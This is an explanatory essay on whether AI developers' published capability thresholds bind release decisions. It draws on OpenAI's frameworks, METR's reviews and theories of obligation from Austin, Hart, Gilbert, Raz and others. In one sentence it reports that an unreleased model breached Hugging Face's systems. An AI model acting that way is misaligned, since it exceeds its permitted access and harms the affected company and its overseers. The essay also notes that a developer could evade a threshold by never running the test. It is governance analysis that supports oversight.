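# Who Must Adopt an AI Capability Threshold Before It Governs Release Decisions

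## What is a capability threshold, and what would make it binding?

A capability threshold is a stated level of ability at which the developer of an artificial intelligence model must add safeguards, hold the model back or stop developing it. Thresholds cover abilities that could help someone cause severe harm, such as making a biological weapon or breaking into a power company's network. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other companies that build the most capable models publish thresholds and say they will apply them before a release decision, meaning a decision about whether to make a model available to the public or to selected users, and on what conditions.

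The company that publishes a capability threshold has usually written it too, and it also runs the test, interprets the result and can rewrite the rule. Whether such a rule binds anyone may depend on whether an outside party adopts it, meaning that the party uses it as a standard for judging, permitting, rewarding or punishing the developer. Rival companies, auditors, regulators and the public could each adopt a threshold in this sense.

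Developers use capability evaluations to find out what a model can do. Testers might give the model a copy of a poorly defended server and see whether it can break in, or ask it the questions a biologist would have to answer to grow a pathogen. They try to use a version of the model that rarely refuses, with the best tools available, since a determined attacker may find a way around refusals. If the model reaches the threshold, the developer has to put safeguards in place. It can train the model to refuse dangerous requests, monitor how people use it, or sell access only to vetted customers. It can also protect the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, from theft. A developer sets out its thresholds, tests, safeguards and decision procedure in a document called a safety framework.

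METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, introduced the idea of such frameworks in 2023. By the time of METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), twelve companies had published one, many after promising to do so at a summit in Seoul. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which more than 100 experts helped to prepare, describes the core of these documents as "if-then commitments". For example, if a model can meaningfully help novices to make and use a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, the developer will tighten security, restrict deployment and monitor use in real time. Someone has to establish whether a model has that ability and judge whether the developer's response is good enough.

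OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), for example, classifies a model's cyber capability as "High" if the model "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations". It could do so by automating whole attacks on "reasonably hardened" targets, or by automating the discovery and exploitation of security flaws that matter in practice. OpenAI commits not to deploy a High model until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. A model reaches the higher "Critical" level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. At that level, OpenAI commits to halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards.

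In a later post on cyber resilience, OpenAI described High as covering models that can "meaningfully assist" with complex, stealthy intrusions. A model could plausibly do that well before it removed any bottleneck, so OpenAI's two descriptions set slightly different thresholds.

### Computing power, risk and ability

A developer could measure things other than ability. *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, compares the main options. One is a compute threshold, which is an amount of computing power used in training. Anyone with the training records can check it, but it is a poor guide to danger because a small model may have a harmful skill that a larger one lacks. The Forum would use it only as a first filter to pick out models for closer study.

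A risk threshold is a stated level of expected harm that counts as unacceptable, usually given as a probability and a size of loss. Aviation regulators, for example, set a tolerable chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour. An AI developer might likewise promise (the figures are invented) that its model will add no more than one chance in 10,000 per year of a cyberattack that kills a thousand people. To check that promise, the developer would need to know how many people will attempt such an attack, how often the model's help will be decisive, and how many attempts defenders will stop. Aviation regulators can base their estimates on decades of accident data, but AI developers have almost nothing comparable, which is the main reason most of them have settled for capability thresholds.

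A capability threshold avoids the need to calculate risk, but it doesn't account for who can use the model. The same skill is far more dangerous in a model that anyone can download than in one that only vetted security firms can use. Choosing the threshold level also still requires a judgment about how much harm is acceptable.

OpenAI's own documents suggest that harm thresholds and capability thresholds can be only loosely linked. Under the *Preparedness Framework*, a harm counts as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or if it costs the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet new laws in California and the European Union, while keeping the first as its foundation. The new framework covers incidents with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses, which lowers the financial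 threshold by a factor of a hundred or more. Yet its middle tier for cyber capability repeats the *Preparedness Framework*'s High threshold almost word for word.

### From a test score to a release

Suppose a company with a framework like OpenAI's has finished training a model called Heron and wants to sell access to it. The company has already published its High threshold for cyber capability, and nobody proposes to change it.

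The company drew that line itself. At OpenAI, an internal group of company leaders called the Safety Advisory Group approves the threat models on which the thresholds are based. The company also decides which dangers get a threshold. In 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from its list because it said persuasion did not fit the definition of severe harm. No threshold would therefore apply to Heron's ability to produce propaganda, even if that ability were very strong.

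Next, someone has to turn "reasonably hardened targets" into a test. OpenAI uses automated evaluations as stand-ins for the capability threshold. It sets a score in advance, the "indicative threshold", and a model that reaches it may have crossed the capability threshold. Suppose Heron's developer picks 100 hacking exercises and sets the indicative threshold at 60, and Heron solves 57.

If the exercises are a fair sample of the attacks that the company worries about, a score of 57 on 100 exercises has a standard error of √(0.57 × 0.43 / 100), or about 5 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 47 to 67, which includes the mark of 60. To cut the margin from ten points either way to three, the testers would need about a thousand exercises. The score may also understate what the model can do, because better tools, more attempts or more computing time can raise it after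 the test is over. For that reason, OpenAI treats any single round of testing as a lower bound on the model's capability. Even a precise score may not match performance on a live network with people defending it, which could be easier or harder to attack than the exercises.

The Safety Advisory Group reads the result. Under the 2025 text, it may take a score below the mark as grounds to conclude that the model is not High and recommend no further action. It may also ask for a deeper study with outside experts. Its finding reflects what OpenAI calls "holistic judgment" on all the evidence. In the newer document, OpenAI adds that it has treated models as over a threshold when it could not rule this out. It took this cautious reading in August 2026, when it announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in a forthcoming model, Astra. By 1 September, in *Path to Astra*, OpenAI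 had concluded that the model did meet the threshold. Bengio and colleagues describe several developers taking similar precautions in 2025. But the statement in OpenAI's newer document describes past practice and does not oblige the company to read the next borderline score the same way.

Suppose the group errs on the side of caution and classes Heron as High. It must then decide whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. An appendix to the framework lists possible safeguards and ways to test them, but OpenAI says it is not a definitive checklist. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a forum critique, approves of the directions for preventing misuse but finds it "very unclear what level of assurance would suffice", which seems right. A developer can set a more exact standard. xAI's criterion for deployment is that its model answers fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions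 on an internal biology and chemistry benchmark. The number removes discretion over whether a given result is good enough, but xAI still had discretion over the standard itself, since it chose the number and developed the benchmark with an outside partner.

OpenAI also allows itself to lower its own requirements if a rival releases a High model without comparable safeguards. The reasoning is based on marginal risk, the risk that one developer's model adds to what other available models already create. This clause makes part of OpenAI's promise a competitor-contingent commitment, meaning one that applies only if rivals take, or fail to take, stated measures. OpenAI must first confirm what the rival has done, judge that the change does not meaningfully raise the overall risk, announce the change publicly and stay more protective than the rival. OpenAI again decides whether it has met these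 conditions.

The advisory group only advises. OpenAI's chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, makes the final decision and may accept whatever risk remains. That person can also decide without the group, which under the framework has no power to "filibuster". The board of directors can reverse the decision, and this is the last check in the document. Bengio and colleagues find no established mechanism anywhere for validating a developer's decision to accept a risk before release.

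Finally, the company can amend the rule. Changes to the *Preparedness Framework* go through the advisory group to the same leadership. OpenAI has committed to publishing material changes to the newer document, with its reasons, within 30 days of making them. Such amendments are not rare. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's framework, from 1.0 in September 2023 to 3.4. In 2025 OpenAI wrote that it expected to update its own framework before any of its models reached Critical. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI was still rewriting it on 18 August, eleven days after deciding that Astra might already have reached Critical.

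Two companies could therefore adopt an identically worded High threshold, get a result of 57 from the same model, and make different release decisions without either breaking the rule. One might order a further study, conclude that Heron is over the threshold, and spend three months building a vetting system for customers. The other might note that 57 is less than 60 and release the model on Friday.

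### What twelve frameworks contain

METR reviewed the twelve frameworks published by December 2025. Nine had capability thresholds, nine had conditions for halting deployment, and eight had conditions for halting development. Only six (those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, G42 and Microsoft) had all three, and Cohere's had none.

The count shows that written stopping conditions are common, but it is much weaker evidence of how firm they are, because it counts very different clauses equally. Under conditions for halting deployment, METR quotes Amazon's statement that it will not deploy a model whose risks its safeguards cannot appropriately mitigate. Under the same heading, it quotes OpenAI's provision that leadership makes all final decisions, "including accepting any residual risks", and xAI's maximum rates for bad answers on particular benchmarks. NVIDIA's entry under halting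 development amounts to a mention of mechanisms to pause "when necessary". METR warns that the policies differ substantially.

A tally of clauses also can't show whether anyone has followed them. Bengio and colleagues note that there are few outside assessments of compliance, partly because the frameworks are recent and public information is scarce. The tally also goes out of date quickly. METR's entry for Anthropic is based on version 2.2 of its framework, which Anthropic replaced in February 2026. And the tally covers only companies that have published a framework. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six others, including Mistral AI and Zhipu AI, that had made the Seoul commitments but had not yet published one.

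### Four meanings of "binding"

Some disagreements about whether thresholds bind are disagreements about facts. Others arise because people mean different things by the word.

A threshold can be binding as an obligation, meaning that the developer owes compliance to someone entitled to demand it. If Heron's developer promises a group of hospitals by contract not to release any High model until an outside firm has tested the safeguards, the hospitals can demand that test, though a reader of the company's website perhaps could not.

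An obligation is enforceable if someone other than the developer can block a breach or impose consequences for it. If the contract provides no remedy, or if the hospitals never learn Heron's score, the obligation exists but nobody can enforce it. Legislatures can provide enforcement where private promises lack it. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework. A statute can also make a standard written elsewhere compulsory, which lawyers call incorporation by reference.

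In a third sense, a threshold is binding if it changes the release decision. Compliance is poor evidence of this. If Heron had solved 12 exercises, its developer would have complied with the threshold and released the model on the day it had already planned.

A threshold can also have a practical effect without outside enforcement. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in part of the training of the company's latest models and a longer hold on its largest planned run. It presents both as the company's own choice. It is hard to say how much the threshold contributed, because OpenAI gives two reasons for slowing down: the possible Critical finding for Astra, and a separate incident in which another unreleased model breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The threshold better explains a smaller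 measure. Once OpenAI determined on 7 August that Astra might be Critical, it required extra monitoring whenever anyone ran the model with tools. This requirement affected development but was not a release decision.

The last meaning is legitimacy, the right of whoever set the threshold to decide what risk others must bear. It is separate from whether anyone obeys the threshold. Even the Frontier Model Forum, which speaks for the industry, accepts that limits on risk involve "normative tradeoffs" and calls for a discussion beyond developers. Heron's developer might always keep to its threshold, under a court-enforceable contract, and therefore delay the release by months. But if an attacker later shut down a town's water system with Heron's help, the residents would still have had no say in how much of that risk was acceptable.

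## What gives a rule authority over people?

Philosophers and lawyers have long disagreed about what gives a rule authority over people. Some say it comes from a threat, and others say it comes from the attitudes of a group, the practice of officials, an agreement between two parties or the good sense of following the rule. Each answer implies something different about who must adopt a capability threshold before it binds.

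Suppose Heron's developer has announced that it will not release a model above level H without safeguards S. Everyone agrees that Heron is above H, that S is not ready, and that the company plans to release Heron on Friday anyway. Would the company be breaking a rule that binds it, and if so, who would be entitled to complain?

Most of the works below discuss acceptance, which is an attitude towards a rule. Adoption means putting the rule to use. The two usually go together, but a rival's executive might privately accept level H as sensible and never apply it, and a regulator might enforce H while thinking it foolish.

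### A rule with a threat behind it

John Austin gives a blunt answer in *The Province of Jurisprudence Determined* (1832). He defines a command as a wish expressed by someone able and willing to harm the person addressed if that person disregards it. On his account, to have a duty is simply to be exposed to that harm, which he calls the sanction.

Under this definition, Heron's developer has not bound itself to anything. Austin concludes that a person who sets a law to himself merely intends to behave in a certain way. A self-imposed penalty doesn't change this, because inflicting it also depends on that person's will. If the developer had promised to give $10 million to charity for every breach, it could cancel that promise along with the rule.

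The threshold can still bind people inside the company. If the chief executive orders the release manager to hold any model above H, and will dismiss the manager for disobeying, the manager has a duty in Austin's sense but the chief executive does not. *Legal Positivism* (Green, 2009) describes the same asymmetry in command theories of law, which represent laws as imposing obligations on subjects but not on the sovereign who issues them. Defenders of these theories grant that a sovereign may limit itself, or that public opinion may limit it, but they do not count such limits as law.

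An outsider, then, must threaten the company to bind it as a whole. The company doesn't have to agree with the demand or think the outsider has a right to make it. The wording doesn't matter either. Austin recalls a petition from Roman soldiers that their superiors were in no position to refuse, and by the same reasoning a minister's polite letter to the company could be a command.

Austin holds that even the smallest chance of the smallest evil creates a duty. If a regulator forbids the release on pain of a $100,000 fine but has only one chance in a hundred of collecting it, the expected cost to the developer is $1,000. The developer would have almost no reason to wait if Heron earns more than that in a day, but for Austin it would still have a duty to. He holds that a reward, however large, creates no duty. The developer might well wait if a hospital chain offered it $50 million for access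 once S is ready, but for Austin the offer would be only an incentive.

Public disapproval is an intermediate case. Austin discusses the "law of honour", which drove gentlemen to fight duels that the criminal law forbade and their religion condemned. He doesn't count it as law proper, because an indefinite public has issued no command and formed no intention to punish, but it can still influence people more than the law does. In a passage that Austin reprints, John Locke doubted that one person in ten thousand could bear the constant dislike of their own circle. A researcher who worked on Friday's release might fear the contempt of colleagues more than a fine that the company would pay.

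Austin also holds that when a government turns a private rule into law, the government is the one that makes the law. Judges have often turned customs into law, and writers then credited the law to the people who had practised the custom. He says these writers forgot that "the copy is the creature of the sovereign". If a legislature copied level H into a statute and attached fines, the legislature would have made the rule, even though the developer had supplied the wording.

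Over a century later, the Oxford legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart argued in *The Concept of Law* (1961) that threats could not explain obligation. In the chapter *Law as the Union of Primary and Secondary Rules*, he tested Austin's definition on a gunman who orders someone to hand over money. The victim is "obliged" to pay, in the sense that fear of the consequences makes paying the better option, but nobody would say that the victim "had an obligation" to pay. The same would be true if a minister with no legal power over releases threatened to cancel the developer's unrelated contracts unless it held Heron back. The developer might give in, but refusing would not breach any duty.

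Someone can also have an obligation without risking punishment. A person who owes military service still has an obligation to report, even if he has bribed the police and will not be punished. Hart adds that people who accept a rule regard a breach as a reason for punishing someone and not just as a sign that punishment is likely. In his example, an observer who notices only that traffic tends to stop when a light turns red could predict the traffic quite well without understanding that drivers treat the red light as a reason to stop. Likewise, an investor might predict that an early release will lower the developer's share price by 3% without ever considering whether the release is wrong.

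The gunman example is a good objection to Austin's definition of duty, but it doesn't show that threats have little effect on companies. A government that cared only about keeping Heron off the market might be content to oblige the developer by threat, as the gunman does.

### Rules that a group shares

Hart replaces the threat with a shared practice. A social rule exists in a group when its members regularly behave in a certain way and treat that behaviour as a standard. They criticise people who deviate, demand that they conform, and think the criticism justified. Hart calls this attitude the internal point of view. Rules of etiquette meet this test, but people don't usually call them obligations. A rule imposes an obligation when the group presses hard for conformity. Usually its members also believe that the rule protects something important in their life together, and they recognise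 that following it may mean giving up something they want. The pressure may consist entirely of disapproval, so a group can have obligations without courts or fines.

If none of the dozen leading developers has ever released a model above H without S, they may be following a rule. But that record would fit equally well if their models had all stayed below H, or if S were so cheap that everyone installed it anyway. Reactions to the Friday release would be better evidence. If the other companies condemned it as a breach, and Heron's developer made excuses or claimed an exemption, they would all be treating H as a standard. If the other companies asked only how well Heron was selling, the dozen would share at most a habit.

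The group could also be much smaller. If the developer's employees regarded a release without S as a serious lapse and said so to each other and to their managers, the company would have a social rule even if no outsider had adopted the threshold. A social rule can also exist when some members of the group reject it and conform only to stay out of trouble. In a group without officials, however, these members must be a minority, because otherwise too few people would be pressuring them to conform.

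More exact conditions come from Cristina Bicchieri, in *The Rules We Live By*, the first chapter of *The Grammar of Society* (2006). Her conditions concern situations in which people's interests partly conflict but everyone could gain from cooperating. A behavioural rule R is a social norm in a population if a large enough part of the population consists of people who meet two conditions:

1. They know that R exists and applies to situations of this type.
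2. They prefer to conform to R, provided they believe (a) that enough of the population conforms to it and (b) that enough of the population expects them to conform. Some people need a stronger version of (b), in which the others also want them to conform and may punish or reward them.

People who meet both conditions are "conditional followers", and a norm exists when there are enough of them. The population follows the norm only if enough of them also believe (a) and (b).

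Bicchieri uses the prisoner's dilemma, a standard puzzle about cooperation, to illustrate the difference a norm makes. In a version with Heron's developer and one rival, each company decides whether to hold back a model above H. With her numbers, each company gets 3 if both hold back and 1 if both release. If only one holds back, it gets 0 and the other gets 4. A company that cares only about these payoffs will release no matter what its rival does, because releasing gets it 4 instead of 3 if the rival holds back, and 1 instead of 0 if the rival releases. A company that follows the norm ranks the outcomes, from best to worst, as both holding back, both releasing, releasing alone, and holding back alone. It therefore wants to do whatever its rival does. If the steps between its four outcomes are equal, it will hold back when it thinks its rival is more likely than not to do the same.

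A norm can therefore exist while nobody follows it. All twelve developers might be willing to hold back on these terms, yet all release because each expects the others to. People do misjudge each other this way. Bicchieri cites a survey from the early 1970s in which every Oregon landlord interviewed was willing to rent to an unmarried couple, but the landlords guessed that only half of the others would be. An announcement from Heron's developer might correct such a mistake if the other companies believed it.

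Some of Bicchieri's other examples describe problems that capability thresholds could also have. A norm about private conduct can keep its public support while many people quietly break it. The same could happen with a threshold, because a model's test results are private unless the developer publishes them. The Ik, a starving people of hunter-gatherers, went out of their way to avoid situations in which their norms of sharing applied. For example, they mended leaking roofs at night so that nobody could offer to help and put them in debt. A developer can similarly avoid a threshold by never running the test that would show its model to be above H.

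A norm does not have to be good, or even popular. People may follow a norm that most of them dislike because each believes the others want it. A norm of releasing a model as soon as a rival does could meet Bicchieri's conditions as well as a norm of holding back.

Hart and Bicchieri both hold that a rule depends on the group that follows it, which makes it hard to account for the people at risk. The residents of a town whose water system Heron could help attack never make a release decision, so they can hardly be conditional followers of a norm about release decisions. Their expectations have an effect only if the developers care about them.

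### Rules that officials recognise

Unofficial rules also have practical weaknesses. Nobody has the power to settle disagreements about what a rule requires, change a rule deliberately, or decide whether someone has broken it. According to Hart, legal systems solve these problems with rules about rules. A "rule of recognition" states how to identify the group's rules, rules of change empower someone to make and repeal them, and rules of adjudication empower someone to decide whether they have been broken.

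A safety framework has rough versions of all three, since it contains a text, a procedure for amending it and a body that reads the evidence. But Hart says the crucial step is for people to acknowledge the text as the proper way of settling doubts, not merely to put the rules in writing.

This makes a difference even inside a company. Two companies could have identical frameworks but staff who treat them differently. At the first, staff learn the release rules by asking what the chief executive has decided, much like the subjects of a kingdom that Hart imagines, where whatever King Rex enacts is law. If the chief executive approves a release that the framework prohibits, they will conclude that the rule has changed. At the second, staff treat the published text as authoritative until someone amends it by the published procedure, so they will regard the same approval as a breach. The chief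 executive can therefore break the release rules only at the second company.

*The Foundations of a Legal System*, the next chapter of Hart's book, sets out two conditions that are each necessary and together sufficient for a legal system to exist. People must generally obey the rules that are valid under the system's own tests. Officials must also accept those tests, along with the rules of change and adjudication, as common standards, and criticise each other for departing from them. Ordinary citizens need only obey. They may do so from fear or inertia, and many have little idea how the system identifies its laws.

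If a statute required every large developer to comply with its own published framework, a judge asking whether H is now law could reason as Hart does about a by-law of Oxfordshire County Council. The by-law is valid because a minister's order authorised it, the order because a statute authorised it, and the statute because Parliament enacted it. No further rule makes Parliament's enactments valid, and one can only observe that courts and officials treat them as law.

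H would bind Heron's developer in the same way, through the statute and ultimately through the practice of the courts. It would do so even if the developer did not accept it, rivals disagreed with it, and most of the public had never heard of it. Without a link of this kind to the practice of officials, H would not be law even if every developer observed it. The link does not guarantee compliance, however. Hart allows that a particular rule can be valid while most people ignore it, as long as they generally obey the legal system as a whole.

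Officials' acceptance explains why a judge should apply H better than it explains why the developer should comply. Himma (2012), in *Coercive Enforcement and a Positivist Theory of Legal Obligation*, argues that legal positivism, the tradition of Austin and Hart, has accounted for the duties of officials but neglected those of citizens. He tries to fill this gap by building on Hart's account of social obligation. The gap is real, because a developer that complies only out of fear of the court looks much like the gunman's victim, except that the officials threatening it hold one another to a common standard.

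Hart didn't think this standard had to be a good one. He writes that a society in which only officials accept the rules might be "deplorably sheeplike", and that the sheep might end up in the slaughterhouse, but that it would still have a legal system.

The American philosopher John Searle treats officials as one example of a "status function", a role that someone or something can perform only because people collectively accept that it has that role. *Human Social Reality and Language* contrasts a pocket knife, which works because of its physical structure, with a twenty-euro note, which works only because people collectively accept that it is money. Status functions usually take the form "X counts as Y in context C". They carry rights, duties and permissions, which give people who recognise them reasons to act that don't depend on what they happen to want.

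People can create a status without any written rule. Searle imagines colleagues who say they had better not decide anything until Sally arrives, and who make her the boss by treating her as the boss. An outside testing laboratory could gain power over Friday's release the same way, if the developer's staff, customers and insurers all came to assume that nobody releases a model above H until the laboratory has approved S. They could take that power away by no longer assuming this, because a status lasts only as long as people keep treating it as real.

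The announcement about H is probably what Searle calls a commissive, a speech act that commits the speaker to do something. Promises are commissives, and Searle says that his promise to give a lecture gave him a reason to get out of bed that morning, whether or not he felt like it. The developer could therefore obligate itself without a new institution, provided that people take such announcements as promises and not as forecasts. To make H the limit for a whole industry, the developer would need to perform a declaration, which makes something true by representing it as true. A chair does this by saying that the meeting is adjourned, but the meeting ends only if the others accept that the speaker is the chair.

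Collective acceptance is less convincing as the source of claims against powerful people. *Restructuring Searle's Making the Social World*, a critical article on Searle's 2010 book *Making the Social World*, objects that people have human rights even where nobody recognises them. If the townspeople have a right not to be put in serious danger for someone else's profit, the developer will wrong them on Friday whether or not any group has accepted H. Searle regards human rights as status functions too, and thinks that a theory of human nature and a set of values could justify them. That justification would give a society a reason to accept the right, but it leaves open whether people have the right before their society accepts it.

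### Commitments that two parties make together

A single other party may be enough to create an obligation. *Joint Commitment* (Gilbert, 2015) starts with what one person can do alone. Sophia decides to have lunch at Cafe Rosso, absent-mindedly walks the other way, and reproaches herself when she notices. Her decision committed her to going, but she could have cancelled it at any time by changing her mind. If the announcement about H merely expresses a company decision, it has the same weak force. Staff who forgot about it and released Heron would be making a mistake, but directors who reconsidered on Thursday and dropped the policy would not.

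A joint commitment is harder to escape because the parties must cancel it together, unless they have some special understanding that allows one to cancel it alone. In the basic case, they form the commitment when each openly expresses readiness to commit to something together with the others, and all of them know that everyone has done so. "Shall we dance?" followed by "Yes! Let's" is enough. Each party also gains the standing to demand that the others comply and to rebuke them if they don't.

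The announcement has no second party. If a group of hospitals replied that they would buy access on those terms, and the developer agreed, the two sides would have a joint commitment. On Friday the hospitals could tell the company to stop, since the agreement is partly theirs. A member of the public who had relied on the announcement would be in a weaker position. Gilbert describes someone who regularly gives food to a homeless person but has never decided, agreed or promised to continue. Morality may require the giver to go on because the other person has come to depend on the food, but Gilbert doubts that expectations and reliance can explain anyone's standing to demand that someone else act.

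The terms of the agreement also matter. In another of Gilbert's examples, Jane tells her husband, "You decide where we go", and from then on he can commit them both. If hospitals let the developer revise H at will, they would have a genuine joint commitment but could demand very little under it. A promise raises a similar difficulty if the promiser can release itself from it.

The hospitals could also have standing to insist on a delay and still be wrong to insist, for instance if Heron were the quickest way to stop an attack already under way. According to *A Theory of Political Obligation*, a review of Gilbert's 2006 book of that name, perhaps her most startling claim is that joint commitments create genuine obligations even when they are coerced or serve an immoral goal. On this view, two developers who agreed to hide a failed test from a regulator would each have standing to rebuke the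 other for confessing. Gilbert can explain how a threshold binds one party to another, but that obligation has no bearing on whether the parties had any right to decide the matter.

Philosophers also dispute how often people are jointly committed. *Intuitions about Joint Commitment* examines whether acting together essentially involves a joint commitment, a disagreement that seems to rest on clashing intuitions. The answer would affect companies that coordinate without ever making an agreement. If several developers had been delaying their models in concert and Heron's developer stopped doing so, someone who shared Gilbert's intuition could say that it owed it to the others to keep delaying until they released it from the commitment, while someone with the opposite intuition could say that it had merely changed its plans.

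### Following someone who decides better

Joseph Raz, a legal philosopher who had studied under Hart, argued in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986) that one person normally has authority over another when the second would do better by following the first person's directives. People do better in this sense if they are likely to comply more fully with the reasons they already have by treating the directives as binding than by working out for themselves what to do. Raz's account does not make authority depend on acceptance.

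Raz thought that a directive should reflect reasons its subjects already have and then replace those reasons in their thinking. His model is an arbitrator. Two people who take a dispute to arbitration expect the arbitrator to weigh the reasons on both sides, and they are not supposed to reopen the argument after the decision.

Heron's developer has strong reasons not to help anyone poison a town's water. Its managers may weigh those reasons badly on Thursday night, with customers waiting and a competitor about to launch. Suppose they would decide correctly in six of ten hard cases if they judged each one afresh, and in eight if they followed a threshold that calmer colleagues had written a year earlier. The threshold then has authority over them by Raz's test, even in the two cases where it gives the wrong answer, as long as the managers can't tell which two those are. They should not weigh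 $5 million a day in sales against the fact that Heron is above H, because the people who wrote the threshold had already weighed the cost of delay.

The same reasoning could give an outside body authority over the company without the company's consent. Whether it does depends on which of them decides better, and the answer can vary by subject. Raz remarks that an expert pharmacologist may not be subject to the government's authority on the safety of drugs. An AI developer might claim a similar exemption because it knows its models better than any regulator does. But it also profits from selling them, and that interest may impair its judgment more than its knowledge improves it.

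Other people's acceptance matters less directly for Raz. He thought a political authority must usually have effective power before it can be legitimate, because it can't coordinate people who ignore it. If level H prevents harm only when all twelve developers observe it, and eleven don't, the twelfth may not follow its own reasons any better by observing it alone.

Stephen Darwall, an American moral philosopher, objected in *Authority and Reasons* (2010) that Raz had shown at most why it would be wise to follow a directive, not why anyone was entitled to demand it. An investor might do best by treating a brilliant friend's advice as an order. If the investor ignored it, the friend could call that foolish but could not hold the investor to account for disobedience. In his earlier book *The Second-Person Standpoint* (2006), Darwall illustrates the distinction with a person standing on someone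 else's foot. A bystander can point out that pain is bad and that moving would end it. The person in pain can also say "get off", which makes a claim on the other person that calls for an answer.

A panel of AI experts is in the bystander's position. Its members may be right that Heron should wait, and the developer may do well to listen. The townspeople can also say that the developer owes it to them not to put them in danger. Darwall holds that people can make such claims on one another simply as members of the moral community, so the townspeople need not have signed or adopted anything. But their claim is against the danger, so H is relevant only if it fairly measures when that danger becomes unacceptable.

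A defender of Raz can reply that governments, unlike brilliant friends, already make demands of people, and that his test shows which of them are justified in doing so. This reply has some force for a regulator that people already recognise, but it doesn't support the authority of a research group that publishes a better threshold than the developer's and declares it binding on the industry.

### Believing in a right to rule

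In *Economy and Society* (1922), the German sociologist Max Weber observed that rulers don't rely on force or material reward alone, but also try to foster a belief that their rule is legitimate. He classified forms of rule by the grounds of that belief. In traditional authority, people believe in the sanctity of long-standing custom. In charismatic authority, they believe in a leader's exceptional qualities. In legal authority, they believe that properly enacted rules are valid and that people put in office under those rules may give orders. A safety framework with named offices and written procedures is set up to have legal authority, but a company's staff might follow it mainly out of faith in the founder.

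For Weber, an order is legitimate to the extent that people regard it as legitimate. This is a fact about their minds and conduct, which a sociologist can investigate by interviewing and observing them. People's acceptance of an order has large practical consequences. Searle, who borrows Weber's word, observes that dictators who look all-powerful are desperately insecure because their powers depend on other people's continued acceptance.

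But people's belief that a company has the right to decide what risk others must bear does not give it that right. Suppose 90% of the townspeople think Heron's developer is entitled to set level H because they have read that independent scientists chose it, when in fact the marketing department did. Their belief will affect how they react on Friday. But when they learn the truth, they will say that they were mistaken and the company never had the right, not that it had the right until that morning.

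Treating the belief as its own justification would also be circular. People who think a regulator has the right to set thresholds base this on what they believe about the regulator, such as that an elected legislature created it or that it hears evidence from those at risk. They could be wrong about either, and an opinion poll would not show whether they are. Theories of legitimacy in the other sense provide a test for such beliefs. Jürgen Habermas's test, for example, is whether everyone affected could agree to a norm in free discussion.

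The authors were not all trying to explain the same thing, and a threshold can pass one of their tests and fail another. Austin's sanctions bear on enforceability and Bicchieri's expectations on practical effect, while Gilbert and Darwall are concerned with what the developer owes and to whom. For the Friday release, their answers are:

| Account | Whose acceptance, and of what | If it is missing | Must outsiders adopt H? |
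|---|---|---|---|
| Austin | Nobody's, but someone must threaten the developer | The developer has an intention and no duty | Yes: one party able and willing to punish |
| Hart, social rule | Most of a group, of H as a standard for criticism | The group has at most a habit | Not for a rule among the company's own staff |
| Hart, legal rule | Officials, of the tests that identify law | H is not law, even if developers follow it | Yes: officials, through a valid law |
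| Searle | A community, of a status and its powers | The status and its powers lapse | Yes, unless the announcement already counts as a promise |
| Gilbert | Each party, of a joint commitment | The developer can cancel alone | Yes: at least one other party |
| Bicchieri | Enough of a population, of H on condition that others follow and expect it | No norm exists, or nobody follows it | Yes: enough other developers |
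| Raz | Nobody's, if following H improves the developer's decisions | H can still have authority | Only if H works through coordination |
| Darwall | Nobody's, if someone has standing to demand compliance | The claim remains | No: people at risk may already have a claim |
| Weber | Those subject to the rule, of its author's right to make it | Obedience depends on force, interest or habit | Yes, but their belief does not prove the right |

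## Can a company bind itself with a rule it can rewrite?

Thomas Hobbes argued in *Leviathan* (1651) that nobody can bind himself. He thought a sovereign is not subject to its own laws, because it can repeal any law that troubles it and so was already free of that law. Anyone who can bind can also release, he wrote, so "he that is bound to himself only is not bound". An AI developer that writes its own capability threshold looks a lot like Hobbes's sovereign, because it can change the threshold whenever it would block a release.

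Philosophers have argued about this ever since. In *The Metaphysics of Morals* (1797), Immanuel Kant tried to solve the problem by arguing that a person, as a rational agent, can oblige the same person as a natural creature. The American philosopher Marcus Singer sided with Hobbes in *On Duties to Oneself* (1959), arguing that a promise doesn't count as one if the person who made it can cancel it at will. In *The Paradox of Duties to Oneself* (2020), Daniel Muñoz accepted that people can release themselves from duties to themselves but denied that this makes such duties incoherent.

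Muñoz seems to be right, because having the power to cancel a rule is different from cancelling it, and staff who overlook a rule still in force have broken it. But this reply only deals with haste and carelessness. It doesn't help when the people who want the release can also repeal the rule and remember to do so in time.

Kant's division is less strange when applied to a company, because a company consists of different people. If the chief executive wants the release but only the board can change the rule, the chief executive is bound by a rule that someone else controls. How far Hobbes's objection applies to a developer therefore depends on who can amend its framework and what they would lose by amending it.

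### Making retreat costly

The American economist Thomas Schelling based his account of commitment on what a person would lose by breaking one. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), he imagines a buyer who would pay up to $20,000 for a house but wants the seller to believe that he won't pay more than $16,000. Simply saying so would achieve little, but the buyer could make an enforceable bet with a third party that he will forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. If he then bought the house for $17,000, he would gain $3,000 on the purchase but lose $5,000 on the bet, leaving him $2,000 worse off. The seller will believe him because the seller can work this out too.

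The bet works because the buyer can't cancel it. Schelling also noticed that textbooks list the right to be sued among the privileges of a corporation. It is a privilege because a company that nobody could sue would find it hard to make a promise that anyone believed.

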